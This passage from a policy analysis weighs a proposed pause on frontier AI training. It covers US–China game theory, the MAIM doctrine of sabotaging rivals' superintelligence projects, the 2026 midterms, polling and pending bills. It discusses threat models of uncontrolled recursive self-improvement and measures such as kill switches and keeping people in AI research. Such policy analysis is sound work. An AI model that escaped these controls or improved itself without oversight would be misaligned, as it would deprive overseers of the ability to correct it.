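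Chinese companies do not seem to have slowed down in response to Amodei either. ChinaTalk described Zhipu and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, as "turning the crank". Zhipu's later delays reportedly came from a shortage of chips, so they don't show whether it is willing to wait.

Some Chinese experts take the danger seriously. According to Pekingnology, the AI governance scholars Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined a discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill at the end of April, where participants stressed that no country can manage the risks of advanced AI alone. The two scholars were not negotiating for their government, but their participation shows that the subject is open to discussion in China.

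Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported, but no written statement from the talks included this.

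Both countries could honour all of that and keep training larger models. The talks could still make a pause easier later. In a stag hunt, each side has to believe the other sees the danger too, and both leaders have now said publicly that AI needs limits.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Hendrycks proposed to deal with rivals through deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states have a reason to wreck a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of it, the rival may be able to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

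Sabotage could escalate from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that it would work because frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. It also says that most laboratories have poor security and that powerful states could cut off the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

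Their main red line is an "intelligence recursion", their term for recursive self-improvement with no people involved. A state that expects to lose its project if it attempts one has much less reason to try. To reduce the risk of accidental war, states would explain beforehand how they would escalate, keep discussing where the red lines are, and avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that looked like preparing to seek dominance. Over time, inspections could replace some spying.

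The paper also recommended that the United States keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and use AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces. It rejected a voluntary moratorium for two reasons. Supporters expected states to stop once models showed hazardous abilities such as hacking, but armed forces want those abilities. And if nobody could check compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too.

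Critics have mainly attacked the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI advances in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Anthropic, for example, estimated that the share of its AI research led by Claude reached 26% in August 2026. A Chinese official watching for a recursion would have had to decide what percentage was too high, and Anthropic didn't publish the August figure until September.

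Spies might learn more, but in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argues that states cannot observe one another's progress reliably enough for deterrence to work. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years. Both sides are mostly extrapolating, since nobody has seen a recursion happen.

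Political scientists at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, raised a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote: a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it attacked, so the threat of attack gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence is useful even against a state determined to race, because it makes that state spend money on protection and steers it away from the riskiest methods. That may be true, but it is a much weaker result than preventing superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise concludes that deterrence would probably slow AI development without stopping it for good. It warns that if developers learned to withstand hacking and other sabotage, missile attacks would be the only threat left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

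It is also unclear whether anyone would carry out the threat. In 2018 the United States said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that China's leaders might rather accept the risk of American dominance than attack an American data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of threat of retaliation as evidence that imprecise red lines can work, since no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But if fear of retaliation protects the grid, it could also protect data centres from sabotage, which would leave developers free to continue.

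Hendrycks and Khoja have better answers to some of the other criticisms. MAIM does not require a state to survive a first strike and retaliate, because the sabotage comes before the dangerous project succeeds. Nor does the victim have to know who sabotaged it. They also argue that a race to superintelligence would tempt states to attack one another with or without a doctrine for it. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models.

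### Whether the 2026 call fits the strategy

In 2025, Hendrycks rejected a moratorium that states would join voluntarily and that nobody could enforce. A law against the biggest training runs would bind American companies but not China, so his objection would still apply between the two countries.

A joint halt with inspections and penalties would fit the earlier paper. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt "without a robust mechanism to detect and deny violations", and hoped deterrence would push states towards building one.

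The United States could also back its law with the threat of sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* interprets the scheme as a country limiting its own AI development and threatening sabotage to make its rivals do the same. The United States would stop its biggest training runs and warn China that it would sabotage any Chinese run above the same limit.

A believable threat of sabotage could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without persuading anyone that the danger is high. Suppose a sabotaged project leaves the country that started it with a payoff of 20, and *q* is the chance that sabotage succeeds. In the payoff table's low-danger case, racing alone is then worth 95 − 75*q*. Once *q* passes about 47%, a country does better by stopping if its rival has stopped.

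Hendrycks's pause would require a different red line, though. In 2025 the line was AI research without people, whereas the pause would forbid large training runs even when people directed every step. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments regard AI training as normal and missile attacks on data centres as unthinkable. The United States would be threatening China over something American companies had been doing a few months earlier, and Chinese leaders might well treat the threat as a bluff.

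So the 2026 call does not have to contradict *Superintelligence Strategy*, but to answer Hendrycks's own objection, it needs a verified agreement or something like the deterrence in that paper. Constantin does not report him offering either on stage.

### If the United States stopped alone

*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is against a country's own interest because it makes a catastrophe more likely, leaves less time for safety research and may not let the winner dominate the losers. These arguments support much of the case for American restraint without waiting for China, although the paper does not call for a unilateral pause.

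In the payoff table, if China races, the United States gets 15 by racing and only 10 by stopping, even in the high-danger case. If one racer brings a 50% chance of catastrophe, two would have to bring more than 80% for stopping alone to be the better choice. If extinction scores −1,000, a much smaller increase in danger is enough. With a 5% chance from one racer, the United States should stop if joining the race would raise it to 8%.

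The case for a unilateral American pause depends heavily on how much danger American companies add. They may add a lot, since they are at the frontier and Chinese developers learn from them. If Chinese progress slowed by half without new American models to distil or imitate, an eight-month American lead would last 16 months after American training stopped.

The United States might also never decide that its lead is large enough to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks that anxiety about China leads Americans to mistake its ambitions for achievements, and warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

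Amodei opposes a unilateral pause. He thinks democracies should keep their lead over China as large as possible because it gives them room to slow down. An indefinite American pause would use up that lead, and a government he considers more dangerous than his competitors would then have the most capable models. Stopping first could also weaken the US in negotiations, because China would already have much of what it might have made concessions to get.

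Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI also thinks the United States would have to make sure China stopped. In an interview published by Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he said the technology to confirm this with confidence does not yet exist. He thinks a treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it, and expects Trump to deal directly with Xi after an AI incident that kills people. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can usually abandon them just as easily, a serious weakness in an agreement meant to last for years.

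A conditional pause would make going first less risky. The United States could stop its biggest training runs for three months and continue the pause only if China stopped too and let inspectors check. If China's leaders were in a stag hunt, this might reassure them enough to stop. If they were in a prisoner's dilemma, they would keep training, and the United States would have lost perhaps three months of its lead. Hendrycks asked for an indefinite pause, so a law based on his proposal would need a clause allowing American companies to resume training if China refused to stop.

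## Whether American politics has room for a pause

Hendrycks thinks the midterms have given politicians room to discuss a pause openly. There is good evidence that voters want stricter rules for AI companies, but much weaker evidence that they want the companies to stop training.

### How much the midterms turned on AI

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, including some of their most surprising races after campaigning against data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott, who had said a year earlier that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, Abbott announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Hinojosa said he had done so "in name only" and promised a moratorium on building them. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown took a Senate seat from the Republican Jon Husted, who had voted for tax breaks for data-centre developers.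 The Republicans' Senate campaign committee had called data centres an "anchor" around Husted's neck, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. But a voter can name several major factors, and most Republicans opposed a data centre in their own area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. In its wider exit poll analysis, CBS News (2026) attributed the Democratic victory largely to the economy and called the election a referendum on President Trump. The AI issue seems to have helped some Democrats, but the party would probably have done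 well without it.

Voters also approved 40 of the 41 local and state measures to limit data centres, including a ban on building them in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% of whom opposed having a data centre in their community. When people were asked to explain, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

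People who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This is consistent with the issue winning Democrats votes, but some people may have decided to vote Democratic first and then adopted the party's view on the issue.

A ban on new data centres also differs from the proposed pause. It stops companies from building data centres even for inference, which Hendrycks would allow, and it leaves them free to train larger models in the data centres they already have.

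### The campaign money

Two networks of political committees fought over AI regulation in the midterms. Public First, which Anthropic partly funds, supports candidates who want stricter rules and says it spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, the industry network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48. But Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence.

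Its most prominent victory came in a June primary in New York, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. UA.News reports in *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* that two committees tied to the industry spent that sum backing Senator Darline Graham in the general election. She lost South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

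Neither network spent much on November's closest races. A late-October analysis by The Intercept, cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that the two had spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general-election races. The election results therefore show little about whether voters would side with one network or the other.

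The reactions of politicians and donors are better evidence for Hendrycks. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees protested about the campaign against Bores. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's money. The new House will also include Scott Wiener, who introduced SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law.

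### What voters say about slowing down

The most widely quoted figure comes from a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. In it, 64% of American adults said AI is developing too fast. The share was about three-quarters among Democrats and half among Republicans (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

That question covers only speed, not what anyone should do about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Los Angeles Times that his main worry was losing his job, and described driverless trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. Someone with this worry could answer "too fast", but Hendrycks's pause might not help them, because a system that drives trucks is arguably a narrow model. Others who give that answer may be thinking of chatbots in schools or of electricity bills.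 Even people who want developers to slow down may not want them to pause.

Three September polls asked more directly about stopping. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. In a YouGov survey for CBS News, most people wanted AI to slow down and very few wanted it to stop completely (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Politico's poll asked about a pause itself, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac's sample size and dates in the table come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

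| Poll | Date and sample of US adults | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 people | Four options on pace | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 people | Views on stopping or slowing AI | Most for slowing, very few for stopping completely |
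| Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 people | Pause more advanced models, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |

Politico's 48% is the figure most favorable to Hendrycks, but it depends on the poll's wording. According to Irtafax, a Ukrainian-language news site, respondents could agree either that AI was already advanced enough and further improvement should pause, or that work on more powerful models should continue because of their benefits to humanity. Neither statement included slowing down. When Quinnipiac offered that option less than two weeks later, 47% chose it and only 30% chose to stop. Some of the 18-point difference between support for Politico's pause and Quinnipiac's stop may come from how each firm found its respondents, but many people who chose the pause would probably have preferred a slowdown.

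Even the 30% who chose a halt in Quinnipiac's poll chose one with a condition for ending it, which Hendrycks's proposal, as Constantin reports it, lacks. The choices in the two polls also left out the possible drawbacks of a pause. CBS News found that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China, and most expect medical and scientific breakthroughs from it. In the Politico poll, nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead was risky. Trump's voters still favoured a pause by 44% to 40%, but a gap that small in a subgroup of the sample could easily be due to chance. Democratic voters favoured it by 58% to 28%.

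Support for other kinds of regulation is far stronger. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Such standards are close to the outside audits in SB 1047, the kind of rule Hendrycks has given up on. For a politician who wanted to please voters, audits would be a much safer choice than a pause.

Voters also worry more about other dangers than about the one behind Hendrycks's proposal. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33% saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%). Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents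 acting on their own. According to HR NEWS, voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Still, a third of the public is a lot of people, and a bad accident could make many more of them consider the issue when they vote.

### What the bills in Congress could stop

Hendrycks is right that politicians can talk about a pause, but members of Congress were discussing a halt before the midterms. In September Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, said that "we need to pump the brakes until we have rules in place". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

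By early December, members of Congress had also proposed three broad bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Could it stop a training run? | Who would decide | Status in early December 2026 |
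|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The July version could, if a company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk"; the revised version lets the government block dangerous models | The commerce secretary in the July version; a Commerce Department regulator in the revision | Revised by Lori Trahan, a Democrat; not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Its main control is a licence before release, which comes after training | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Put forward by Adam Schiff, a Democrat; not passed |
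| SAFE AI Act | Probably, through emergency halt orders and later through limits on capabilities or inputs | The commerce secretary and the department's AI testing centre | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, if the run was meant to produce superintelligence or certain systems leading to it; also includes a pause on advanced AI | Congress, through the ban itself, and a new federal department | Introduced in September; not passed |

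The original FRONTIER Act allowed a suspension only for a particular company and only when danger was imminent. The commerce secretary could then have suspended or restricted that company's development, with civil or criminal penalties if it refused, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under Hendrycks's pause, the government would not have to prove that any particular training run was dangerous. METR doubts that Anthropic's present methods would detect a rise in risk, so an official who had to show imminent danger might lack the evidence until it was too late.

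Of the three, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to the proposed pause. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs wrote the draft with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whose campaign Public First supported. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, limit how fast capabilities grow. CAISI could also restrict the "inputs to the development of frontier models". If inputs include computing power, the agency could cap the size of training runs, and a low enough cap would amount to a pause. CAISI could also order companies to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research, which Hendrycks's proposal does not cover.

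A cautious agency might never use these powers, though. Hashim and colleagues add that the emergency halt orders would be available almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill on the first day of its new session in January 2027, those measures would not start until July 2028, a year after the date by which some people expect AI to train its successors on its own.

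The Sanders–Casar bill is the only one of the four that includes a general pause. In *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the libertarian magazine Reason describes the bill as banning superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pausing advanced AI development. The ban's definition is a weak point. According to a summary quoted by WLRN, it covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that are capable enough to dominate people. If Hodak is right that today's models count as AGI, the first part of that definition might cover some products already on sale. A limit on the size of training runs would avoid that argument.

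Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the original FRONTIER Act would, for three years, have overridden state laws on building AI models, including the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. By contrast, none of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the original act with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version.

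Passing any of them will be difficult. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. In the Senate, a minority can block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to proceed, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the elections. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in both houses, or 67 senators and 290 members of the House if everyone voted. Until his term ends in January 2029, a pause needs either his consent or the votes of many Republicans.

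### California and the courts

A state law would not need Trump's signature or 60 votes in the Senate. California's proposals of November 2026 include emergency shutdowns and Newsom's recommended cap on computing power for automated AI research. The federal AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July, would similarly require developers to be able to suspend or shut down their advanced systems, including by cutting off users. An emergency shutdown would usually come after something had gone wrong, whereas the proposed pause would stop a company from training the system in the first place.

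California could in principle go further and limit training itself, since several leading developers are based there. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide what becomes of the proposals.

On 12 November, advocacy groups sued five AI companies. A court could order the companies to halt training only if it found a legal ground, and the order would ordinarily bind only those companies. Lawsuits of this size tend to take years. Even if the groups won, they might get damages or safer products without any limit on the size of training runs.

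### The White House and other opponents

Trump has rejected a slowdown, chiefly because he fears it would give China an advantage. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's call for pacing, he wrote that no industry's leaders had ever asked for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN.

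He prefers voluntary commitments. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that he called an agreement on AI safety principles "morally binding". Senator Schiff replied that there was "too much profit motive" for this to work. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the Boeing 737 Max as a precedent. Boeing was under pressure to catch up with Airbus and hid the aircraft's limitations, and people died.

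The administration has nevertheless moved some way towards oversight. The SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say that Schiff's licensing bill would in effect write the administration's current approach to releasing models into law. Trump raised the possibility of more controls in July. He seems firmly opposed to a slowdown but willing to accept checks that let development continue. Some Republicans in Congress take a similar position. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, argues that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast.

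The industry's political network also objects to strict rules because it wants more freedom to develop AI. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of its support, said after the elections that federal legislation must preserve "American innovation and competitiveness". Companies would still compete on reliability, security and price during a pause, as its supporters could answer, but a company in a country without the pause could also compete on capability.

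Critics of the leading companies fear instead that rules will protect whoever is already ahead. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. A licensing system could well favor the leading companies, since a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more revenue than a start-up can.

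Whether a pause would give the leading company an advantage depends on where Congress sets the limit on training compute. If the limit equals the largest run anyone has completed, rivals can catch up. But if one company already sells a model trained with 10^27 operations and Congress sets the limit at 10^26, that company keeps its model and nobody else may train one that large. Competitors would have to wait for better algorithms to make up the tenfold difference, which would take about 15 months if algorithms became six times as efficient each year, or about 40 months if their efficiency only doubled each year. Congress could avoid giving the leader this advantage by making it withdraw the larger model or license it to competitors, but Hendrycks wants existing products to stay on the market.

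Audits and licences might entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, but a long pause could ruin them, because they depend on investors who are paying for future models. Trump's suggestion that regulation would bankrupt the industry is therefore a serious objection to a pause, but a weak one to the audits that most voters want.

### After the summit

In an account published three days after the panel, Constantin reports Hodak's objection and names no legislator who took up the proposal, and Hashim and colleagues trace none of the three December bills to it. On 30 November, Amodei rejected a pause, repeating a view he had held since September. Lotz attributes Anthropic's training delay to safety and security concerns.

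Sanders called for a pause again in a Senate speech in early December, in which he described AI as a "national emergency" and also urged a ban on superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). His bill already contained a pause two months before the summit, so the speech is not evidence that Hendrycks persuaded him.

Casar, his partner on the bill, has a narrower aim for the next Congress. In November he called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority, Reason reports. The ban would cover AI research done by existing models, which Hendrycks's proposal does not. It would be harder to enforce than a limit on model size, since inspectors would need to know whether people or AI were doing the research. But it could win over politicians who want AI companies to keep people in charge and don't want to stop the companies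 from training larger models.
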